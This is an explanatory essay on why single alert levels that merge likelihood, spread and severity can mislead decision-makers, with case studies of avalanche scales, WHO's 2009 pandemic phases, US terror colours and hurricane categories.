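# Single alert levels that combine likelihood, spread and severity

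## What an alert level is and which quantities it can carry

An alert level is one step on an ordered public scale, usually a number, colour or word, that an authority assigns to a hazard or event. Avalanche forecasters in Europe and North America publish danger levels from 1 to 5 through the winter. Volcano observatories, health agencies and nuclear regulators have their own scales, astronomers have one for asteroids that might hit the Earth, and several AI developers now sort their models into similar tiers. Each scale combines several facts into one symbol, but the facts differ between scales, and readers can rarely tell from the symbol alone which ones it includes.

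An invented county faces three hazards. The river has an 80 per cent chance of flooding 25 cellars this year, at $20,000 a cellar. An old dam upstream has a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing this year, which would destroy 8,000 homes worth $250,000 each. Smoke from burning fields is certain to drift over all 200,000 residents every autumn, and it costs each of them about $2 in throat lozenges and lost time. The county's emergency office measures all harm in dollars and multiplies the likelihood of each hazard by the number of cellars, homes or people affected and the loss for each. The expected loss is $400,000 a year for each hazard, so the office puts all three at level 3 of 5.

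| Hazard | Likelihood this year | Spread | Severity | Expected loss | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | 80% | 25 homes | $20,000 per home | $400,000 | 3 |
| Dam failure | 0.02% | 8,000 homes | $250,000 per home | $400,000 | 3 |
| Smoke | 100% | 200,000 people | $2 per person | $400,000 | 3 |

The office's arithmetic is correct, but the flood requires pumps, the dam an engineer and an evacuation plan, and the smoke a notice asking people to shut their windows.

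### The quantities behind the level

Likelihood is the probability that a stated harmful event happens within a stated period. For example, a commuter might estimate a one in ten chance that tomorrow's 8:15 train will not run. A general complaint that the trains are unreliable is not a likelihood, because it doesn't specify an event or a period.

Spread is how many places or people a hazard reaches, regardless of how much it harms each one. A head cold that goes round a whole school has a wide spread. Severity is how much harm the hazard does where it strikes, so a broken hip from a fall on the ice is severe even if only one person in the street slips. Spread and severity together give the size of the loss, and multiplying that by the likelihood gives the expected loss. A $600 phone with a one in twenty chance of breaking this year has an expected loss of $30. An insurer would start from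 roughly that figure when setting a premium.

Confidence is how good the evidence behind an estimate is, as distinct from the probability the estimate states. Most people would give a 50 per cent chance both to heads on a coin toss and to either player in a tennis match between two strangers, but only the coin estimate is based on a great deal of experience. The table does not record confidence, although the county's flood figure might be based on a century of river records and its dam figure on one engineer's hunch.

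Usage varies on this last point. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a standard reference in risk analysis, defined probability itself as a numerical measure of a "state of confidence". That definition is reasonable, but it means "confidence" can refer either to a probability or to how sure an assessor is of that probability. These can differ, since an assessor can be very sure, on excellent evidence, that a probability is low.

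Kaplan and Garrick argued against using expected loss as the single number, even though it already combines the other quantities. They saw risk as probability *and* consequence, and objected that defining it as probability *times* consequence equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance, as the county did with its dam and its river. They proposed instead a list of triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, each giving what can happen, how likely it is, and how much damage it does. Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst down gives a curve that shows the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage. An expected loss keeps only the average. Kaplan and Garrick thought a single number was not enough to express risk. They thought a single curve was not enough either, because the analysts may also be unsure where it runs, so they wanted a family of curves.

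The choice of summary can change which of two risks ranks as worse. *Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices* (MacKenzie, 2015) compared deaths on American roads and on scheduled airline flights from 2005 to 2009. By average deaths per million miles, the roads were several times worse. Using the same accident records, MacKenzie then added to the average a tenth of the standard deviation, which measures how widely outcomes scatter around the average. This made the airlines come out worse, because one rare crash can kill fifty people.

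### Order without distance

The steps of an alert scale have an order but no fixed distance between them. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, called this kind of scale ordinal and gave the hardness of minerals as a classic example. His test is to ask what relabelling a scale can survive. An ordinal scale survives any relabelling that preserves the order. Suppose a forecasting service replaced its levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with their squares: 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. Every hazard would keep its rank, so the new labels would serve just as well as the old. But the old level 4 was two times the old level 2, and under the new labels the same pair stands at 16 and 4, a ratio of four. A ratio that changes with the labels was never a fact about the hazard. (Adding or averaging levels runs into the same trouble.)

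One level can be called twice another only if the scale has a true zero and equal ratios. MacKenzie states the condition as I(λX) = λI(X), which means that if every consequence becomes λ times as bad, the index must become λ times as large. A carefully designed index from 0 to 100 can meet this condition, but a scale of five colours cannot.

Swiss avalanche data show how uneven the steps between alert levels can be. Winkler, Schmudlach and colleagues (2021), in *On the correlation between the forecast avalanche danger and avalanche risk taken*, compared 784 accidents with more than two million points on ski tourers' recorded tracks. The risk of an accident was 5.5 times as high at level 2 as at level 1, and 3.2 times as high at level 3 as at level 2, which made level 3 about seventeen times as risky as level 1. Accola (2022), in *Avalanche risk recalculated*, points out that the risk rose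 about fourfold per level on average, where the usual assumption had been a doubling. So few tourers went out at level 4 that the sample held only one accident at that level, and the plausible range for the risk ran from 2.4 to 127 times that of level 1. It is therefore unclear from these records how much riskier level 4 is than level 2. Because the tourers had read the forecast and adjusted their plans, the figures measure the risk they took rather than the state of the snow.

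When a scale doesn't state the distances between its levels, readers tend to assume them. According to *Danger Scale*, the official American explanation of the avalanche levels, danger increases exponentially from one level to the next. But in *A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale* (Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues, 2023), backcountry users placed each level on a line from 0 to 100, and 65 per cent of them perceived the scale as linear.

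### What the reader cannot get back

Suppose assessors rate likelihood, spread and severity on four steps each, and the alert scale has five levels. The ratings can combine in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways, so each level covers about thirteen combinations on average. Adding a four-step rating for confidence would raise the total to 256 combinations, or about fifty-one per level. Because the mapping is many-to-one, a reader who knows only the level cannot work out which combination produced it. The combination rule, meaning the procedure that turns the separate ratings into one level, determines which combinations share a level.

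Avalanche forecasting uses a mapping of this kind. The European Avalanche Warning Services (EAWS, 2025) define the danger level as a function of snowpack stability, the frequency distribution of that stability across the region, and avalanche size. These correspond roughly to likelihood, spread and severity. In November 2025, Müller, Techel and Mitterer described the updated matrix that European forecasters use to determine the level from these three factors.

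In North America, the definitions of the avalanche danger levels themselves combine spread and severity. Juneau's *North American Public Avalanche Danger Scale*, the Alaskan city's guide for its residents, lists three alternatives under "Considerable", the third of the five levels. Forecasters may expect small avalanches in many areas, large ones in specific areas, or very large ones in isolated areas. A skier who hears only the word "Considerable" cannot tell which. Small avalanches can occur on almost any steep slope in the first case, while in the last most slopes will hold but one that fails may bury everything below it.

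Grouping values into bands also loses information. Safety engineers often read a level off a risk matrix, a table with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* warns that if each likelihood band and each severity band covers a factor of ten, the risk within one cell can vary by a factor of 100. Two accidents in the same cell may differ as much as losses of $10,000 and $1 million a year.

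### Forecasts and ratings of past events

Forecasters issue some levels, such as an avalanche level or a tornado watch, for events that may never happen, so these levels have to account for likelihood in some way. Other scales rate an event that is already under way or over. Seismologists calculate an earthquake's magnitude after the ground has shaken, and survey teams rate a tornado by the damage it caused. By then the event is certain, so there is no reason to score its likelihood. Confidence in the rating can still matter, since the first estimate of a magnitude may be wrong.

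A rating of current conditions can mislead people who read it as a forecast. From 1995 to 2014, New Zealand's volcano scale, which ran from 0 to 5, described what a volcano was currently doing and was not necessarily predictive. For *Communicating the status of volcanic activity* (2014), Potter, Jolly and colleagues interviewed 19 scientists and 13 users of that scale, including emergency managers and aviation and insurance staff. A volcano could be at level 1, "unrest", while the scientists' written bulletin forecast an imminent eruption. Some users admitted that they often didn't read the bulletin if the level hadn't changed, because they assumed it only confirmed what they already knew.

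Most interviewees wanted the scale to include forecasts. Others objected that volcanoes are too hard to predict and that scientists would lose credibility each time a forecast eruption didn't happen. The version that took effect in July 2014 still rates current activity, but it has a second level of unrest for volcanoes that have become more restless and may be more likely to erupt, so it indirectly conveys a little about likelihood.

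The same study shows how much an alert level can depend on the quantity it grades. A violent eruption on an uninhabited island would rank high on a scale of volcanic intensity but near the bottom on a scale of risk to society, where a much smaller eruption under Auckland, a city of 1.4 million, would rank well above it. Potter and colleagues asked participants to rank five possible foundations for the scale, and 17 did. Both scientists and users ranked risk last, apparently because estimates of it were so uncertain. Scientists clearly preferred to grade visible activity, while users slightly preferred a hybrid that graded activity during unrest and the extent of the dangerous area during an eruption.

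### Why authorities want one number

The first reason to use alert levels is speed. Papale criticises the practice at length in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, but grants that levels work well when minutes matter, as when ash advisory centres alert airlines. Levels are also easy to remember. MacKenzie recommends categories over a numerical index when the audience is a whole nation. One New Zealand user wanted each level explained in "a one or a two liner" and said anything longer would go unread.

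A level can also trigger a fixed response. In New Zealand, the aviation authorities use a volcano's alert level to set the size of the restricted zone around it, so nobody has to negotiate the radius during an eruption. Much of the appeal for officials is that they can settle such questions in advance.

In practice, the expected response can influence which level scientists choose. Potter and colleagues watched New Zealand's volcanologists vote on alert levels over several years. When the evidence was close to a threshold, some hesitated to vote for the higher level because they knew what emergency managers would do and feared a false alarm. Others voted for a higher level to prompt a response. Papale concludes that scientists who set levels become decision-makers without a mandate. He argues that the levels don't correspond to steps in nature and are useful only because of the actions people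 attach to them. He wants scientists to give officials a probability, or preferably a probability distribution, and leave the decision to them.

This is persuasive for a threatened city, where evacuation is very expensive and officials have time to study a distribution. It is much less persuasive for the public. Papale observes that people handle statistics badly, and he accepts alert levels where precautions are cheap. Specialists may not rely much on the level. One New Zealand emergency user, asked about an eruption nearby, said they would make a phone call rather than look at the table.

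Every useful summary discards information, so that alone is not a case against a single number. Winkler and colleagues accept that five avalanche levels, of which forecasters use only three on 98 per cent of days, inevitably lose detail, but they still think a simple number may be worth the loss to someone planning a tour by hand. Anyone who designs or judges such a scale needs to ask when the loss does harm. In the invented county, a resident deciding whether to read the full notice loses little from a bare "3", but the dispatcher choosing between sending pumps and sending a dam inspector cannot work from it at all.

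## Choosing the quantity the level should track: pandemic phases and colour-coded terror alerts

The emergency office in the invented county first chose expected loss as the quantity to track, then left others to find a use for it. A better order is to list the decisions the level will trigger and the quantity each depends on, then choose what the level will track. In the county, sending pumps depends on how many cellars will probably flood this week, and evacuating the valley depends on how soon the dam might fail.

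The 2009 influenza pandemic shows what can happen when the list and the scale don't match. The World Health Organization (WHO) had a six-phase scale that tracked how far a new virus had spread. Many governments tied their emergency plans to it, but some of their most expensive decisions also depended on how ill the virus made people. The fullest account is WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of a review committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine. Because WHO convened the committee, the findings in WHO's favour deserve a little caution, but the committee read WHO's internal files and made many criticisms.

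### What the phases counted

WHO posted the criteria on 25 April 2009, two days after laboratories had matched the virus in Mexico to one found in California. Phases 1 to 3 covered animal viruses that could not yet sustain an outbreak among people. The upper three phases were these:

| Phase | Criterion | Probability of a pandemic | Main action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The new virus passes between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | Medium to high | Affected countries attempt rapid containment; others prepare |
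| 5 | The same virus has caused sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries of one WHO region | High to certain | Affected countries carry out their national plans; others prepare for an imminent response |
| 6 | It has also done so in at least one country of another WHO region | Pandemic in progress | As in phase 5 |

Phase 4 requires only that the virus can keep spreading among people, while phases 5 and 6 depend on how many countries and regions it is spreading in. No criterion concerns how many patients die or need hospital care. WHO did give the probability of a pandemic for each phase, but a pandemic meant phase 6, so that probability was also about spread.

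The count is also a rather crude measure of spread. A virus that infected 50 million people in one large country would stay at phase 4, while modest community outbreaks in two countries in one region and a third country in another would raise the alert to the highest phase.

The 2009 criteria leave out severity, so both the 1918 and 1957 pandemics would have been phase 6. WHO estimates that each patient infected between 1.5 and 1.8 other people in 1918 and about 1.5 in 1957. The 1918 virus killed 2 to 3 per cent of those who fell ill, or 20 to 50 million people worldwide, while the 1957 virus killed less than 0.2 per cent, or 1 to 4 million people.

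WHO was not using the word "pandemic" oddly. The standard dictionary of epidemiology, which *The effect of the definition of 'pandemic' on quantitative assessments* quotes, also defines a pandemic by the area and usually the number of people it affects, without mentioning severity. The difficulty lay in what governments wanted to do with the number. A health ministry could have set the phases against its own decisions like this:

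| Decision | What it mainly depends on | What the phase supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Try to stop the outbreak at its source | Whether the virus is still in one area | A rough answer |
| Look for first cases and ready the national plan | Spread to other countries | A good answer |
| Order vaccine | Future spread, severity and the age groups at risk | Spread only |
| Close schools | Local spread, and whether the illness is bad enough to justify the cost | Spread in the world, not in the town |
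| Add intensive-care beds | The number of critically ill patients expected in the country | Almost nothing |

### From phase 3 to phase 6 in seven weeks

On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States found that patients in Mexico and two children in California had the same new strain of H1N1 influenza. Two days later WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared an international public-health emergency but left the phase at 3.

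Chan raised the level to phase 4 on 27 April. The main action for that phase was rapid containment, in which health workers would distribute antiviral drugs widely in the affected area and quarantine contacts within three weeks of the first cases. WHO gave up on containment the same day. Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official in charge of health security, told journalists that night that the virus had already spread too far for it.

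WHO moved to phase 5 on 29 April, when nine countries had a total of 148 confirmed cases. The scale worked well here, because spread was the right guide for sending out drugs that countries might soon need. WHO began shipping three million courses of antivirals, originally meant for containment, to 72 countries. Most had arrived by the middle of May, and the countries praised the speed of delivery.

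Meanwhile the reports of illness became less frightening. On 11 May WHO wrote that outside Mexico the virus tended to cause "very mild illness in otherwise healthy people", although it noted that patients with severe or fatal infections were strikingly young. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. Fukuda told the press that a move to phase 6 would mean only "greater spread of the virus", not more severe illness, though he conceded that people would expect a higher number to call for more concern. On 11 June Chan declared phase 6 and described the pandemic as moderate.

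### What governments and the public inferred

Governments had mostly planned for H5N1 bird flu, which had long been expected to cause the next pandemic. It had killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections, though it rarely passed from person to person. WHO had examined 119 national plans before 2009 and found that 68 per cent followed its phases, so a rise in the phase could set off measures designed for a far deadlier virus. Some countries began acting on the global phase before they had any cases. Health officials from the Americas who met that September reported that their planned measures did not entirely suit a virus that was milder and spread more easily. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control likewise noted, in *WHO's Final Report on the functioning of the International Health Regulations (IHR)*, that plans generally assumed a severe pandemic and lacked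 flexibility.

The evidence about the public is more indirect. Fukuda's explanations show that WHO expected people to misread the phase, but not how many did. Measuring that would take experiments on how people read warnings. WHO probably added to the confusion by using "mild" and "moderate" for both one patient's illness and the whole pandemic, without defining either word. *The swine flu vaccine, public attitudes, and researcher interpretations*, a review of research on attitudes to vaccination, notes that when WHO declared the pandemic, it considered the severity comparable to seasonal flu, except that young and healthy people seemed to suffer more. Anyone following the news would have had to reconcile that assessment with the highest level on the scale.

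The phase also had a direct commercial effect. Some vaccine manufacturers had advance-purchase agreements with governments that took effect when WHO declared phase 6. The trigger therefore depended on spread alone, although a vaccine's value depends just as much on severity. Some countries ended up with unused batches, partly because of the phase, but also because public concern had faded by the time supplies grew and trials had shown that one dose was usually enough, where planners had expected two. Poorer countries had too little vaccine because advance agreements reserved much of the early production for rich countries. WHO eventually sent 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but most arrived long after they would have done the most good, according to a 2014 commentary by Fineberg in the New England Journal of Medicine, summarised in *Fineberg: 5 years after H1N1, world still not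 ready for pandemic* by CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service.

### The dispute over "enormous numbers of deaths"

Until 4 May 2009, a WHO web page described influenza pandemics as worldwide epidemics "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". That day WHO removed the phrase without marking the change. On 5 May it added that pandemics could be mild or severe. Critics later accused WHO of quietly changing the definition so that it could declare a pandemic, and some suggested it had done so to enrich vaccine makers.

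WHO's explanation was that the old text described a lethal H5N1 pandemic, and that its web pages had used "pandemic" and "H5N1 pandemic" interchangeably. To test this, the WHO review committee compared the official plans of 1999, 2005 and 2009. Under the 1999 plan, WHO would declare a pandemic once a new virus had spread between countries "with consistent disease patterns indicating that serious morbidity and mortality is likely". The 2005 plan listed severity among the factors that might help distinguish phases 3, 4 and 5. Only the 2009 plan clearly separated severity from the phases.

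The committee concluded that none of the plans had made severity a defining requirement and that WHO could reasonably deny having changed the definition. That is a generous reading of the 1999 sentence, which looks very much like a severity condition. But the timing is strong evidence against the critics' account, because WHO began revising the plan in November 2007 and released a draft for public comment in October 2008, months before anyone knew of the new virus. The critics were right that severity had once played a part, but there is no good evidence that WHO dropped it to declare this pandemic.

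The committee also found no sign that commercial interests had influenced the decision. It concluded that WHO had been slow to declare phase 6, waiting until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. By the time the committee established this, WHO had lost a good deal of trust, partly through its own fault. It first publicly answered the charge of commercial influence in December 2009, almost five months after the charge appeared. It kept the names of its emergency advisers secret until August 2010, when it disclosed that five of them, and an outside adviser to the group, had declared potential conflicts of interest. It also stopped its routine press conferences after declaring phase 6, which made the people who could explain the alert level harder to question just as it reached its maximum.

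The criticism grew stronger in hindsight. According to CIDRAP, Fineberg's commentary gave estimates of 105,700 to 395,600 deaths from the pandemic, about as many as in a fairly mild ordinary flu season. However, the pandemic took more years of life because so many of the dead were children and young adults.

### WHO's case for leaving severity out

WHO had considered a severity scale but did not build one into the phases. At a consultation in April 2008, its experts looked at a five-step American index based largely on the case fatality rate (the share of patients who die), which ran from under 0.1 per cent to over 2 per cent. WHO decided that a fixed index of this kind could not work for the whole world.

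Early in an outbreak, the case fatality rate is very hard to estimate. Suppose doctors confirm 500 cases of a new infection and 12 of the patients die. The measured rate is 2.4 per cent, which puts the disease in the top category of the American index. If another 19,500 people had the infection and recovered at home without a test, the true rate is 0.06 per cent, which puts it in the bottom category. Spread is much easier to observe, because a few laboratory-confirmed clusters are enough to show that a country has an outbreak.

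The reports that reached WHO in 2009 were just as hard to interpret. Of 899 patients in hospital in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of those 58 died. Canada and the United States at first reported sporadic, mild cases. Comparing hospital admissions did not help much, because Mexico initially admitted every known case to slow the spread, some countries admitted every pregnant patient, and poor countries had few beds. On 28 April WHO's staff concluded that they did not have enough data to judge severity globally. As late as August, advisers to the US president described 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths as possible, and the middle and top of that range proved to be about five times too high.

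Waiting for better data would also have had drawbacks. In *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic*, Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues (2009) describe the standard predicament early in an epidemic, when officials must act while they are still unsure how big the problem is. Vaccines are the clearest example, since the first doses were ready about 20 weeks after scientists isolated the virus, and governments had to order them well before anyone knew how severe the pandemic would be.

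These are strong reasons for keeping severity out of the criteria for a global phase. If the phase had depended on severity, WHO might have had to delay declaring it for months, or move it up and down as the fatality estimates changed. But these reasons don't justify a vaccine contract that takes effect on the phase alone. A government ordering vaccine in June 2009 had to guess at severity whatever WHO did, and it would have been better off writing down that guess, with a range, than using "phase 6" as a substitute.

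### What the Fineberg committee recommended

The WHO review committee thought the definition of a pandemic could continue to depend on spread alone, provided that WHO measured severity separately and reported it to decision-makers alongside the phase. It suggested a "basket of indicators", including hospital admissions, deaths, the groups most at risk and the strain on health services, with the uncertainty of each estimate stated. WHO and its member states could practise on seasonal flu every year. The committee also wanted numerical definitions for words such as "moderate". This was sensible, because participants in WHO's discussions in June 2009 had been so uneasy about the word "mild" that they considered a scale that started at "moderate" and rose through "aggravated" to "severe".

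Fineberg later gave the reason in one line that CIDRAP quotes: "the decisions about response logically depend on both spread and severity".

The committee also complained that the scale had more phases than there were different things to do. WHO's own table of main actions has only three sets of actions for the six phases: one for phases 1 to 3, another for phase 4 and a third for phases 5 and 6. The committee proposed three phases instead: baseline, alert and pandemic. It also noted that countries had been using the phases to plan in advance, to describe the global situation and to trigger action at home, and it recommended separating these uses. The phases had worked best for planning. As a trigger, they came too late for the countries the virus reached first and too early for those it reached last. WHO has since revised its alert system, though in 2014 Fineberg thought it had still not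 fully settled the role of severity.

### Four considerations in one colour

The United States took the opposite approach with its terrorism warnings, combining nearly all the relevant considerations in one level. *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002) created the Homeland Security Advisory System, which ran until 2011 and had five levels, green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). Officials were to set the colour by weighing how credible and well corroborated the information was, how specific or imminent the threat was, and how grave the consequences could be. The text in govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2002) calls for "qualitative assessment, not quantitative calculation" and gives no rule for weighing these factors against each other.

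Credibility and corroboration concern confidence, imminence bears on likelihood, and gravity is severity. Suppose several reliable sources describe a plan to burn down an empty warehouse on Saturday, while one anonymous caller mentions nerve gas in an unnamed city at an unspecified time. Officials could defensibly choose orange for both, even though the warehouse needs a police guard this weekend and the call needs investigators, and perhaps a quiet check on hospitals' antidote stocks. A careful reader could look up the published meaning of a WHO phase, but not what orange meant on a given day, because the officials who set it might have had any of several reasons.

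The colour rarely changed. The government raised the national level from yellow to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003, each time for about a month or less. After that it changed the level only for particular sectors, such as public transport and aviation. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* noted in 2009 that the government had never lowered the level to green or blue. In practice, the national scale had only two levels, yellow as the default and orange.

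Federal agencies had their own protective measures for each colour, so officials had steps to take when the colour changed. The public got much vaguer instructions. In August 2009, when the country was at yellow and all flights were at orange, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) web page *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) advised everyone to prepare an emergency kit and a family plan, stay vigilant and report anything suspicious. This advice was reasonable at any colour, so the colour added little to it. Fifteen months later, DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still listed flights at orange.

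A task force reviewed the system in the summer of 2009. Many members of the public who sent it comments associated the colours only with airports, according to BanderasNews (2009). The task force found indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst (quoted in Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*). According to *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009), it thought a warning system had lasting value, identified the public and institutions as the two main audiences, and recommended cutting the five levels to three. The homeland-security blog Security Debrief reported that members disagreed about whether to keep the colours. The task force also found that the system had no dedicated staff for a crisis, and asked for written criteria for changing the level.

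The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, has no permanent level. The department issues an alert only when it has credible information, whereas credibility used to be just one factor in choosing the colour. According to the University of Tennessee's *Homeland Security*, each alert calls the threat either "elevated" or "imminent", summarises what officials know and are doing, and recommends steps for individuals, businesses and governments. The single word now mostly conveys urgency. The drawback, as with New Zealand's volcano bulletins, is that people have to read the text to learn the rest.

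### A checklist for choosing the quantity

1. Who will act when the level changes, and what will each of them decide? The public and the police may need separate messages.
2. What does each decision depend on? If the answers differ, one axis may not be enough, which the same-response test can check formally.
3. Will assessors know that quantity by the time the decision falls due? If not, publish an estimate and its range beside the level.
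4. Does every step change what somebody does? Merge the steps that don't.
5. Which contracts, laws and plans already refer to the level? Find out before raising it.
6. Do all the official descriptions match the criteria, including the old web pages?
7. What evidence would bring the level down, and who decides?

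## Testing whether one number is enough for the decision

An alert level is enough for a decision if every hazard at that level calls for the same response. To apply this same-response test, a designer picks a level, finds the most different hazards that the rules allow at that level, and works out what a particular person should do about each. If the answers differ, that person needs more information than the level provides. The result depends on who is deciding, as with the resident and the dispatcher in the invented county.

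### The cost-loss model

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for working out the right response, the cost-loss model, whose history *Predictability and economic value* traces back to 1922. Suppose a town has to decide each winter evening whether to grit its roads. Gritting costs $2,000. If ice forms on untreated roads, the crashes and delays cost $20,000. Call the cost of protection C, the loss L and the probability of ice p. A town that grits pays C whatever happens, while a town that doesn't grit pays pL on average. Gritting is therefore cheaper when

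pL > C, or p > C/L.

Here C/L is 0.1, so the town should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 10 per cent. The meteorologists Palmer and Richardson use the same ratio in *Decisions, decisions…!* to explain how a forecast user can turn a probability into a decision.

The formula assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. Grit doesn't prevent every crash, so a more general rule is to protect when the likelihood multiplied by the *avoidable* loss exceeds the cost. The avoidable loss depends on the protective measure as well as the hazard, so a number that describes only the hazard may not be enough to decide what to do.

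Suppose a house faces two hazards. Hazard A is a leak with a 0.5 chance of causing a $4,000 loss, and Hazard B is a flood with a 0.01 chance of causing a $200,000 loss. The owner can buy either of two measures, each costing $1,000. One gives full protection, and the other is a small pump that prevents only the first $4,000 of loss.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.5 | 0.01 |
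| Loss | 4 | 200 |
| Expected loss | 2 | 2 |
| Average saving from full protection | 2 | 2 |
| Average saving from the pump | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 |

Full protection is worth buying against either hazard, because it costs 1 and saves 2. The pump is an equally good purchase against A, but against B it costs twenty-five times what it saves. An owner who knew only that each hazard had an expected loss of 2 could not tell that the pump is worth buying only against A.

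Expected loss works for full protection because full protection removes the same fraction of the loss, 100 per cent, from both hazards. A measure that removed half of each loss would also save the same amount, 1, in both cases. The pump, however, removes all of A's loss but only 2 per cent of B's. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to expected loss therefore matters most when the available measures work much better on one hazard than on another.

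### Ruin and borrowed fire engines

The cost-loss rule minimises average cost over many decisions, which suits a town that grits its roads forty nights a year, but a household may face hazard B only once. *Meteorology 5540*, a set of University of Utah course notes, warns that the rule may not justify protection against a small chance of a catastrophe, even though the catastrophe could ruin someone who followed the rule.

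Suppose the household has $50,000 in savings, and an insurer offers to cover either hazard for $3,000 a year. The expected loss from each is $2,000, so the rule is to decline both policies. Declining is sensible for hazard A, since the household can pay for a $4,000 repair itself. But many careful people would buy the policy for hazard B, because they could not recover from a $200,000 loss. The sensible response differs between the two hazards even though the price and the expected loss are the same.

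Spread can cause a similar failure when places rely on help from their neighbours. Imagine two regions of ten counties each. Every county owns five fire engines, and a wildfire in any county takes twenty to control. In the northern region, lightning starts one fire a year, in a different county each time. The southern region has no fires for nine years out of ten, but in the tenth year a drought leads to fires in all ten counties at once. In both regions, each county has a 10 per cent chance of a fire per year, so the region averages one county fire a year.

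The burning county in the north can borrow fifteen engines from its neighbours. The southern counties would need 200 engines in total but own only 50, so an agreement to lend each other engines would not help. They need help from outside the region, or plans to evacuate early. Any scale that rated each county by its own likelihood and severity of fire would put all twenty counties at the same level.

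### When one axis is enough

A single axis is easiest to defend when there is only one action to take. A head teacher who can only open or close the school on a snowy morning needs to know whether the risk is above or below the threshold for closing. However, people who face the same kind of choice may have different thresholds. A gardener who can cover her roses with an old sheet should do so at a 5 per cent chance of frost, while a fruit grower who has to hire a helicopter to stir the air might wait for 40 per cent. A frost warning issued at 20 per cent would come too late for the gardener and too early for the grower. Both would do better with the probability, which is still a single number.

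One number can also be enough when the dimensions rise and fall together. As a river rises above its banks, it usually reaches more houses and stands deeper in each, so a flood officer can judge both spread and severity from the gauge height. Before relying on this, the designer should check that the dimensions move together across the hazards the scale covers.

Sometimes one dimension is fixed, as in the gritting example, where the loss from an icy night is always about the same and only the likelihood changes. In other cases, assessors may have no useful estimate of a dimension when the decision has to be made, as with the severity of the new influenza virus in April 2009. The case for leaving an unknown dimension off the scale is weaker than the case for leaving off a fixed one, because the unknown dimension may turn out to matter a great deal.

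The remaining condition is severe time pressure. People on a beach who hear a tsunami siren have minutes to get uphill, and a separate rating of wave height would only delay them. The siren works because the authorities have chosen the response beforehand and taught it to the public. If people still have to choose between several responses and are given only a level, they have to guess in a hurry.

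The Saffir–Simpson hurricane scale and the main severity score for software flaws are good cases for the test. Each measures one thing fairly well, but people often misread it as a measure of risk. Readers could make the same mistake with AI capability tiers.

### Hurricane categories and the water

The US National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* rates a hurricane from 1 to 5 by its maximum sustained wind speed alone. The agency says the category estimates potential property damage. It also warns that hurricanes of every category can produce deadly floods and storm surge (seawater that the storm pushes ashore), which may force people to evacuate.

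*Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities* (Muller, Idzik and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 80 per cent of deaths from 1963 to 2024 to water, including 36 per cent to freshwater flooding and 33 per cent to storm surge. According to National Hurricane Center figures on the American Meteorological Society's blog, surge's share of direct deaths fell from 49 per cent in 1963 to 2012 to 11 per cent in 2013 to 2022, while the share from freshwater flooding rose from 27 to 57 per cent and the share from wind rose from 8 to 12 per cent.

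Wind can still kill many people in a single storm. According to EarthSky, Hurricane Helene caused 65 direct wind deaths in 2024, the most in the United States since 1963, and falling trees caused 61 of them. But flooding and landslides killed 94 people, 77 of them in the mountains of North Carolina, far from where the storm came ashore in Florida.

Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*, invented ten storms and matched each to a historical hurricane. Three of them have identical winds. The last column gives their levels on the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, a proposed replacement for the Saffir-Simpson scale that counts surge and rain as well as wind. A storm's overall level is never lower than its highest rating on any of the three hazards.

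| Historical parallel | Wind | Storm surge | Rain | Saffir–Simpson category | Proposed category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fran (1996) | 120 mph | 8 feet | 8 inches | 3 | 3 |
| Katrina (2005) | 120 mph | 20 feet | 12 inches | 3 | 5 |
| Sally (2020) | 120 mph | 4 feet | 31 inches | 3 | 5 |

Category 3 passes the same-response test for someone deciding how to protect windows, because the wind is the same in all three storms. It fails for someone deciding whether to leave. A 20-foot surge would flood low-lying coastal streets that a 4-foot surge might barely reach, and 31 inches of rain could flood a valley well inland. This matters because people frequently use the category to decide whether to evacuate, as the geographer Jennifer Collins told Guzzo in *USF professor leads push for hurricane scale to include storm surge*.

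Mol, Collins and their colleagues showed the invented storms to about 4,000 residents of hurricane-prone coastal states. Everyone saw the expected wind speed, surge and rainfall, along with either the Saffir–Simpson category or the proposed one. People who saw the proposed category were better at identifying the main hazard. They were also more inclined to evacuate from storms that the proposed scale rated at least two categories higher than Saffir–Simpson did. These were stated intentions about imaginary storms, so they may overstate what people would do.

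It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the new overall number, because the warnings on the proposed scale also gave a separate category for each hazard, which alone could have helped people pick out the main one. The overall number is still not enough for evacuation decisions. The storms modelled on Katrina and Sally both get a 5, though the Katrina storm is mainly a reason to leave the coast and the Sally storm a reason to get away from rivers and low ground. In *Reconsidering the Saffir-Simpson Scale*, Paxton, Collins and Myers (2024) used focus groups to study what people worry about in a hurricane and proposed separate ratings for wind, surge and rainfall, which fit these decisions better.

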